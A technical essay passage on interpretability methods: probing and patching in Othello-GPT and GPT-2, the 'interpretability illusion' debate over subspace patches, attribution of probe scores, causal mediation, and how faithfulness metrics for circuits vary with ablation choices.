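Setting a property to a new value is more informative than removing it, because it should change the output in a particular way. The best-known success is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board, and trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations.

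To test whether the model used this information, they altered the activations until the probe's prediction for a chosen square changed. They repeated this at several successive layers, since later layers could otherwise recompute the original board from the moves. The model's predicted moves then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board, even for boards that can't arise in a real game.

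If flipping one disc in an Othello model's internal representation of the board shifts its predictions to the moves that are legal on the edited board, that is strong evidence that the model uses the representation. Flipping a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, often several squares away, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the right set. The test works well partly because the rules of Othello specify the correct output for every board. In ordinary text, changing a property such as sentiment rarely leads to such a precise prediction.

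The original probes were non-linear because linear probes did poorly at distinguishing black discs from white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes worked once the labels were "mine" and "yours" from the current player's point of view. The players take turns, so the "mine" direction corresponds to black on one move and white on the next. Adding the linear directions to the activations also changed the predicted moves as intended. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher's labels don't match how the model represents the property.

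### How a patch can create its own pathway

An intervention can also give the expected output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace an activation along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. For a direction v of length 1,

patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h is the activation in the run being changed and h′ is the activation from the other prompt. The patch can change the output only if the prompts have different projections onto v and moving the activation along v affects the output. But v may be a combination of two unrelated directions, one along which the prompts differ and another that affects the output.

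Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but stays at 0 on every input. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| What we patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
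|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ separately, in the same run | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

In the fifth row, the projections of the two runs are 5/√2 and 1/√2. Multiplying the difference by v adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. All of the difference comes from h₁, but the patch passes half of it to h₂. The network now gives the output for an input of 5, although h₃ is still 1. The patch changes the output through a route that the network never uses on its own.

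Makelov and colleagues expect such a misleading direction in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream, for two reasons. First, many properties of the text are likely to be readable from dimensions of the neurons' activation space that have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, these make up at least three quarters of the dimensions, because the layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual-stream entries. Second, the matrix can write in essentially any residual-stream direction, including ones that the layer doesn't normally write along.

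Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal about which of the two names came first. MLP 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. The team used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for a patch that would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They ran the search both in MLP 8's neurons and in the residual stream after layer 8.

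| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP 8's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, keeping only what the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction computed from the name movers' attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |

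A reduction above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Patching the direction in MLP 8 roughly halves the logit difference, but most of this effect disappears when the part of the direction that can't reach the output is removed. Patching the whole layer slightly helps the right answer. Before the patch, MLP 8's output hardly distinguished the two name orders along the direction that shifts the name movers' attention, but afterwards it distinguished them strongly.

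The residual-stream direction looks much more genuine, and some of the evidence comes from an internal metric. For the last row, Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient of the difference between the name movers' attention scores for the two names. This gradient is the direction that changes the difference fastest, and computing it doesn't require the model's output. Its cosine similarity with the direction found by the search is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The search therefore found something close to what the name movers read.

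"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports a similar result for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the paper searches an MLP layer for one direction whose patch would change "Paris" to "Rome". It finds directions that work in many layers. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which does not affect the layer's output, eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

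This also helps explain why ROME can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues had found. ROME changes a stored fact by adding a simple (rank-one) matrix to an MLP layer's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on one direction of the activation. Without the disconnected part, the intervention produced less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

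### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, object to calling these results illusions. Their most convincing criticism is of the factual-recall experiment, which fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the one answer it was fitted to produce. To count as a representation of location, it should also work for landmarks outside the training set.

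The name experiment is less open to this criticism because its test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position, reporting that the effect is strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

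Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP 8 result too weak to need explaining. The patch changed only 4.2% of answers, while they often see success rates around 85% in their own work. They note that the logit measure can exaggerate small effects. For example, lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves its logit advantage but doesn't change the prediction. This warning about ratios is fair, but GPT-2's usual advantage for the right name is about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. A circuit search would probably flag a component with that effect, even if the component rarely changed the answer on its own.

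Their third argument is that the illusion test also rejects the correct direction in the toy network. They remove the disconnected part of h₃'s direction and find that patching from x = 5 into x = 1 then gives an output of only 1.8. But the formula requires a vector of length 1, and the one they use, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the apparent illusion worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.

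The test still can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, because the bad direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 once we remove its disconnected part and rescale the rest. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, so removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test isn't a general definition of a faithful direction, even though their example doesn't show what they claim.

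They also warn against inferring that a model uses a property from how its activations are distributed, citing work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on predictions in tasks involving that concept.

A deeper disagreement is about what counts as the true mechanism. MLP 8 might contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel, so that patching one direction disturbs the balance. Makelov and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out, but they found an even stronger misleading direction in an MLP with random weights. A random layer can't have learned to balance two signals, so finding such a direction in MLP 8 isn't evidence that the layer has learned anything about the task.

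In practice the two groups agree on where to search. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they could change about 70% of answers through the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% through the MLP's neurons.

### Do trained probes avoid this problem?

In the athlete study, Google DeepMind's team expected less trouble from such illusions when patching a trained probe's subspace, because it hadn't optimised that subspace to change the output. The toy network supports this reasoning. The difference between the mean activations for x = 5 and x = 1 is (4, 0, 4), which has a zero component for the dormant value h₂. Patching along that direction gives (5, 0, 5) and the right output through the normal route. More generally, a difference of means has no component along any direction in which the two classes have the same average.

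Logistic regression doesn't have this guarantee. It can give weight to such a direction to cancel noise in another one, as with sentence length in the earlier example about true statements. If that direction also happens to affect the output, a patch could activate it, but only by accident. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, looks for directions that change the output.

It also helps that the team's probe reads the residual stream, since everything earlier layers write at that token position must pass through it. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no direction that every later component ignores. In the name task, they also computed the difference of means between the two name orders. It had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the direction found by the search, although patching it had a smaller effect. This is one task in one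 small model, but it is the most direct evidence here that a simple trained probe can find a direction the model uses.

A trained probe can still have the milder problem in the two-feature example. Suppose we patch along (0.6, 0.8) from an Italian landmark, where a = b = 1, into a French one, where a = b = −1. The two landmarks' scores differ by 2.8, so the patch adds 1.68 to a and the output goes from −1 to 0.68. The answer changes to Italy, as expected, but only 0.72 of the 1.68 comes from the difference in a. The other 0.96 comes from the difference in b, which the model doesn't use.

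A successful patch along a trained probe's directions shows that later layers use something in that subspace. The team proposed to infer only this, and their claim is reasonable as long as it goes no further. The patch doesn't show that every direction in the subspace matters, or how much each one contributes to the effect.

### Tracing a probe score instead of a token

Palit and colleagues describe a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform...". The model may detect that the message is toxic and still predict a harmless word such as "removed". Tracing the logit of "removed" would explain that prediction but not how the model detected the toxicity.

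Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, traces the score of a toxicity probe instead. It works as follows:

1. Fit a difference-of-means probe for the concept, using the residual stream at the last token.
2. Replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a set of sparse features in which a feature from one layer can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of several later layers.
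3. Run a prompt, holding the non-linear parts fixed so that the remaining paths are linear.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the probe score along these paths, including paths through other features.
5. Keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect. These features and the connections between them form the attribution graph.

With the non-linear parts fixed, the influence of a feature on the probe score through direct paths is

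influence = Σ_s f_s · J_s · w

Here f_s is the vector that the feature writes to the MLP output of layer s, J_s is the linear map from that output to the probe's position, and w is the probe's direction. Replacing w with a token's logit direction gives the usual kind of graph, so researchers can compare the two graphs on the same prompt.

Palit and colleagues did this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using 50 prompts per concept for the ablations. They grouped each prompt's features by whether they appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both, then removed each group in turn. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B, followed by the share of prompts on which the model's top next token changed.

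| Features removed | Toxicity | Sentiment | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 28.31 | −21.44 | 41.87 |
| Probe only | 41.28; 0% | −12.11; 0% | −16.39; 0% | 29.84; 25% |
| Token only | 101.82; 100% | 28.70; 100% | −20.91; 92% | 41.84; 100% |
| Shared | 36.50; 38% | 0.57; 30% | −11.24; 17% | 2.93; 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features lowers the toxicity score by 60% and changes no top tokens, while removing the token-only features changes every top token and lowers the score by less than 1%. A circuit search that measured only the toxicity score or only the top token would therefore miss features that strongly affect the other.

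### How separate are the two sets of features?

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating a token depend on separate circuits, but the features shared by the two circuits make this hard to accept. For toxicity, about 166 shared features lower the score by 66.02, slightly more than the 61.24 from about 190 probe-only features. For truthfulness, the shared features lower it by 38.94 and the probe-only features by 12.03. Some features are specific to one target, but the circuits also share an important part.

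The grouping method also makes a clean separation more likely. A feature that matters a lot for both targets goes into the shared group, so the other two groups contain only features for which the attribution has already predicted an unequal effect. The ablations usefully test those predictions, which could easily be wrong because an attribution graph treats much of the model as fixed, but they don't measure how much of the whole computation is separate. A probe-only feature may also still have some effect on the token, if that effect fell below the 80% cut-off. This could explain some of the 25% of tokens that changed for truthfulness.

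Some of the separation may be automatic, because a feature in a layer after the probe can't change the probe score, even if it affects the next token. The paper doesn't make clear whether the token-only group includes such features, but the sizes of the graphs suggest that it does. In Llama-3.2-1B, the token graph has about 371 features when the probe is at layer 1 and about 372 when it is at layer 14. If the token graphs stopped at the probe's layer, we would expect the first to be much smaller. A fairer test would remove only those token features that are in layers before the probe.

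The appendices contain no ablation of equally many random features. The only random baseline is for how often features appear, and the features that best predict the probe score appear 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. In Gemma, the token-only group is 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only group, so removing it might change more tokens simply because more features are removed. Size can't be the whole explanation, because for toxicity in Llama the token-only group is smaller (about 203 features against 244), yet removing it changes every top token, while removing the probe-only group changes none. But without a random control, we don't know how far removing 190 random active features would lower the probe score.

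An unchanged top token is also weak evidence that the output doesn't depend on a group of features. The probabilities could shift a lot without changing which token is most likely, and toxicity might affect a later word instead. The change in the logit difference between the top two tokens would be more informative. Finding no changes in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of top-token changes of up to about 6%. The prompts also appear to come from the concept datasets rather than from quotations in neutral reports, so the experiment doesn't directly test the example that motivated the method.

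The results in Llama-3.2-1B are more mixed. Removing probe-only features lowers the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10 and the reasoning score from 0.60 to 0.39, again without changing any top token. The truthfulness score changes by only about 0.001, but its probe is at layer 1 and barely beats guessing, and the probe's graph has only about 11 features of its own. This result therefore reflects the lack of a usable probe more than it tests separation. The sentiment score goes from −0.47 to 2.40, crossing zero and ending up about five times as far from it, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude. Removing these features affects the score but doesn't simply remove the sentiment signal.

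The paper also tests whether a graph's shape predicts the probe's accuracy. A regression on 35 graph statistics, such as how concentrated the influence is in a few features, predicted probe accuracy across Gemma's layers with a rank correlation of 0.91. The test held out whole combinations of concept and layer, but from the middle of the network onwards, graphs at neighbouring layers overlap by about 90%, so a held-out layer may look almost the same as one in the training data. In Llama, the correlation within each concept was only 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero, and predictions for concepts outside the training data were poor. These statistics are not yet a reliable way to judge a probe without labels.

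The features also raise a more basic doubt about what some of the probes measure. For toxicity, two features in the first layer carry most of the signal. One responds to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. These are reasonable signs of toxicity, but they suggest that the probe detects offensive words more than intent. The feature for expletives and slurs is also the most informative sentiment feature, the one that was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues interpret it in that context as a marker of film-review style, which is hard to reconcile with its response to slurs.

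One of the main truthfulness features responds to names of cities and countries. Many of the training statements were about the locations of cities, and false statements such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka" contain place names just as true ones do. The main text describes another feature as a detector of factual claims, but an appendix describes it as a feature for city names. If the probe partly measures geography, a component that only recognises place names could raise the truthfulness score without helping the model tell true statements from false ones.

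## How to check an internal metric against the output

An internal metric can change a lot while the output stays the same, as with the toxicity features that changed a probe's score but never the next token. Five tests can show whether a metric is relevant to the model's answer:

1. Patch the component that the metric measures, and check that the output changes.
2. Move the measured quantity in small steps, and plot the output against it.
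3. Patch each upstream component in turn, and compare its effect on the internal metric with its effect on the logit difference.
4. Repeat the important upstream patches with the measured quantity held fixed, and see how much of the output effect disappears.
5. Repeat the experiment on new prompts, with random directions and unrelated heads as controls.

### Patching and moving the measured quantity

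If the metric is a name mover head's attention to "Mary", the simplest check is to replace the head's output with its output from a prompt with other names. If the logit difference falls, the answer depends on something in the head's output. This doesn't show that the answer depends on the attention weight, because the patch also replaces the value vectors. A null result isn't conclusive either, since ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small barely affects the answer.

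Changing the attention weight itself is more specific. The researcher sets the weight on "Mary" to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and rescales the head's other weights so that they still sum to 1. For a probe, the researcher instead adds multiples of its direction to the residual stream. The values should stay within the range the model produces on ordinary prompts, because a response to an extreme value may not occur in normal use.

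The slope of the plot is used to convert internal effects into logits. If the logit difference falls by 0.5 for every 0.1 of attention weight removed, an upstream patch that lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.5 should reduce the logit difference by about 1.5 through this head. If the curve flattens near the normal value, small internal effects there barely change the output. For a probe, a steep slope shows only that the model uses something along the probe's direction.

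### Comparing the effects of upstream components

The internal metric and the logit difference have different units, so it helps to divide each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, as Bhattacharyya and Wein do for the logit difference. Suppose three upstream heads have these effects:

| Upstream head | Share of the attention gap | Share of the logit-difference gap |
|---|---|---|
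| A | 40% | 35% |
| B | 40% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

Head A is what we hope to find. Head B controls the attention, but something hides the effect or makes it irrelevant to the answer. Head C affects the answer by another route. The few large effects matter more than the many near zero, whose order is mostly noise, so a single correlation over all the upstream heads can be misleading here.

Even for head A, similar effects don't show that the head changes the answer through the name mover's attention. It might change the attention and, separately, write the name's direction into the residual stream.

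### The mediated share

Holding the attention fixed can separate these two possibilities. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio to 13.1.

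They then measured how much of such a change passes through a given neuron or attention head. They measured the direct effect by changing the word while holding the component at its original value. They measured the indirect effect by keeping the original word but setting the component to the value it takes when the word is changed.

The same method works if the intervention is a patch to head A:

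1. Run the clean prompt and save the name mover's attention weights.
2. Patch head A and record the fall in the logit difference, say 2.0.
3. Repeat the patch, but overwrite the name mover's attention weights with the saved ones. Suppose the logit difference now falls by only 0.5.

mediated share = (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 75%

The attention therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0 logits, matching the prediction from the slope in the earlier example. To hold a probe score fixed instead, the researcher adds the multiple of the probe's direction that restores the clean score.

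The 75% is approximate because effects don't always add. Suppose a patch changes both a head's attention to a token and the value vector at that token. The head's contribution is the product of the two:

| Attention | Logits per unit of attention | Contribution | Fall from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (clean) | 5.0 (clean) | 4.0 | |
| 0.4 (patched) | 2.5 (patched) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 (held fixed) | 2.5 (patched) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
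| 0.4 (patched) | 5.0 (held fixed) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Holding the attention fixed removes 1.0 of the 3.0 logits (33%), but changing only the attention lowers the contribution by 2.0 (67%). Both calculations are correct. They differ because attention and value interact, so it is best to report both.

Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is non-linear. Some components did amplify or suppress each other's effects. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) refined the definitions so that the two effects always add up to the total, but the interaction still has to be counted in one or the other.

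Self-repair causes another error. Suppose patching head A removes 3.0 logits through attention and 0.5 by another route, and backup heads then restore 1.5, for a total fall of 2.0. With attention held fixed, the patch removes only 0.5, which may be too little to trigger the backup heads. If they stay inactive, the calculation attributes (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0, or 75%, of the effect to attention. But attention carried 3.0 of the 3.5 logits lost before the repair, or 86%.

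The main route's share of the total effect can also exceed 100% if the other routes oppose it, and the share becomes meaningless when the total effect is close to zero. Researchers should always report the effects in logits alongside the share.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper on models that process images and text, reports a related score, the "mediation fraction", for every attention head. It finds that only a handful of heads score far from zero and concludes that the models have little redundancy. This doesn't necessarily follow, because redundant heads can also score near zero.

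### New prompts and controls

A direction's effect on the output is informative only if most other directions don't have a similar effect. For a probe, the control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and position. For a head, the control is to patch unrelated heads from the same layer, preferably ones with outputs of similar magnitude.

*Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) uses random baselines to test circuits behind a model's usefulness scores for data samples. Setting a circuit's activations to zero left a correlation below 0.1 between the original and new scores, compared with above 0.89 for the random baselines. This is good evidence that the circuits affect the scores, but not that they work as described.

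Testing on new prompts shows how far the result generalises. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ only narrowly when exploring a hypothesis, and prompts that vary everything it covers when confirming it. In the name task, that means varying the names, their order and the sentence template. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts its circuits from 1,000 prompts per task and measures accuracy on 200 others.

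A circuit can also transfer between tasks in only one direction. In an arithmetic example from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the circuit for problems with three numbers also worked for problems with two, but the circuit for two numbers worked only for problems with two. Testing only the first circuit would have suggested that both kinds of problem share one mechanism.

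### When the internal and output effects disagree

| Result | Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal effect, no output effect | Self-repair | Hold the suspected backups at their unpatched outputs. An output effect should appear. |
| Internal effect, no output effect | Redundant route: a later component needs only one of two signals | Patch both routes together. The output should change, although neither patch changes it alone. |
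| Internal effect, no output effect | Saturation | Use the logit difference instead of probability, then try prompts on which the model is less certain. |
| Internal effect, no output effect | Unused reading | Move the quantity across its normal range. Neither the output nor the later components should change much. |
| Output effect, no internal effect | Another route outside the measured head | Hold the head's whole output fixed. The output effect should remain, and path patching can locate the route. |
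| Output effect, no internal effect | The head's values changed, not its attention | Restore only the head's values. The output effect should mostly disappear. |
| Both effects | Separate routes from one upstream component | Hold the internal quantity fixed. The output effect should hardly shrink. |

The hardest conclusion to establish is that the model doesn't use the quantity a metric measures. Even if it does, changing that quantity may leave the output the same because an undiscovered redundant route compensates. It is safer to claim that the output doesn't depend on the quantity for the prompts and interventions tested.

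### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits

These tests concern one metric, but researchers also need a way to compare whole circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, covers four tasks, including the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To score a circuit C, it replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt and computes

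faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for ∅ and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. A researcher could also use an internal metric as m to check whether the circuit reproduces a name mover head's attention in addition to the answer.

The benchmark repeats this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, plots faithfulness against size, and computes two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is best. Leaving out GPT-2's negative heads could push faithfulness above 1, which would improve the first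 score but worsen the second.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had an average distance of 0.75, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the best methods. Patching each connection individually gave 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the best gradient-based estimate gave 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual patching did worse in Qwen-2.5 because they used fewer examples for this slower method, and because the effects of individual connections may not predict what happens when many change together. The second caution also applies to any list of upstream components patched one at a time.

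The benchmark's other track is closer to testing a probe. It checks whether some part of an activation stores a particular variable, such as whether an addition needs a carried one. It runs the model on "17+25=" but replaces that part with its value from "30+47=", which needs no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

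For the carry variable, the best score in Llama 3.1 8B was only 65%, and Gemma 2 2B did no better than chance. Scores were much higher for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Replacing the whole residual-stream vector at the best layer transferred the answer token with 100% accuracy, but even this perfect score shows only that the answer passes through that vector, not which direction carries it.

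*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same faithfulness ratio with mean ablation and adds a completeness score, computed by ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If both are high, the model can also do the task without the circuit.

### Different circuits with the same score

Faithfulness depends only on what a circuit outputs, so two different circuits can both score perfectly. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such pairs by penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. In GPT-2, they found two circuits for the name task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. When all other connections were set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every prompt, but the two shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Chen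 and colleagues call this close to chance, although random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

The circuits may be less independent than this suggests. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, accuracy was 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the shared connections matter a great deal or the rest of the model interferes.

Across 20 searches for the name task, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core. Three of the 11 gave 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input through MLP 0 to the values of head 10.7, then to the output.

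Head 10.7 is one of the negative heads, which lower the right name's logit in the full model. A possible explanation is that the three-connection circuit includes nothing that could direct the head's attention, so the head attends equally to every position. If it lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it lowers the subject's logit more because the subject appears twice. The circuit would then get the right answer from how often each name appears, which need not be how the full model does it.

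Chen and colleagues also argue that no single one of the three connections is necessary. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. This is puzzling, since removing one link from a chain should be enough to disable it. When they banned all three connections, the search failed on the full task but succeeded on each name order separately. A single order is easier because the answer is always in the same place, so the model doesn't need to find the repeated name.

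Their broader claim that circuits aren't unique has better support, because other search methods had the same problem. One produced different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it tested the heads in each layer. The output metric also mattered. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits for the name task shared 6.4% of their connections when the search optimised only the task's answer, but 34% when it had to match the full output distribution. Requiring a circuit to reproduce an internal metric as well might narrow the choice of circuits further.

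Repeated searches by Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with different connections don't necessarily use different mechanisms. The team also compared circuits for copying rarer and more common words. Each circuit's distinctive connections helped on the other prompts too, and a core of connections shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to use different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

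### How the ablation method changes the score

The original study of the name task reported that its circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit in several other ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% when the test respects token positions |
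| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentage for each prompt instead of dividing the average logit differences | Higher |

The last change matters because a few prompts can dominate an average of percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 1.1. The percentages are 100% and 1,100%, which average 600%, but dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's gives 124%. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A mediated share has the same problem, so averaging the effects before dividing is safer.

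An average faithfulness score near 100% can hide large errors in both directions, so some researchers recommend reporting the variation between prompts. But a poor score on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is missing something important. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes most such scores to how the faithfulness formula interacts with the distribution of connection effects.

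Makou and colleagues found that the scoring method had an even larger effect. Some tests keep all of a head's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit.

Some of these choices change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input, so replacing its value with one from another input has no effect. Setting it to zero, however, breaks the model. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit only if working out the position counts as part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation of the name circuit tests the mechanism that makes GPT-2 predict a name at all, while mean ablation mainly tests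 how it chooses between names.

Miller and colleagues also tested the athlete circuit in Pythia 2.8B. Its accuracy was 0% when they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from an athlete who plays another sport, because those activations push the model towards the wrong sport. Accuracy was much higher when they used averages instead. They point out that this doesn't refute the original study, which was looking for where the model recalls the sport, not for a complete circuit. The result also doesn't affect the 98% accuracy of the probe that replaced the model's second half, because that test left all the earlier layers intact.
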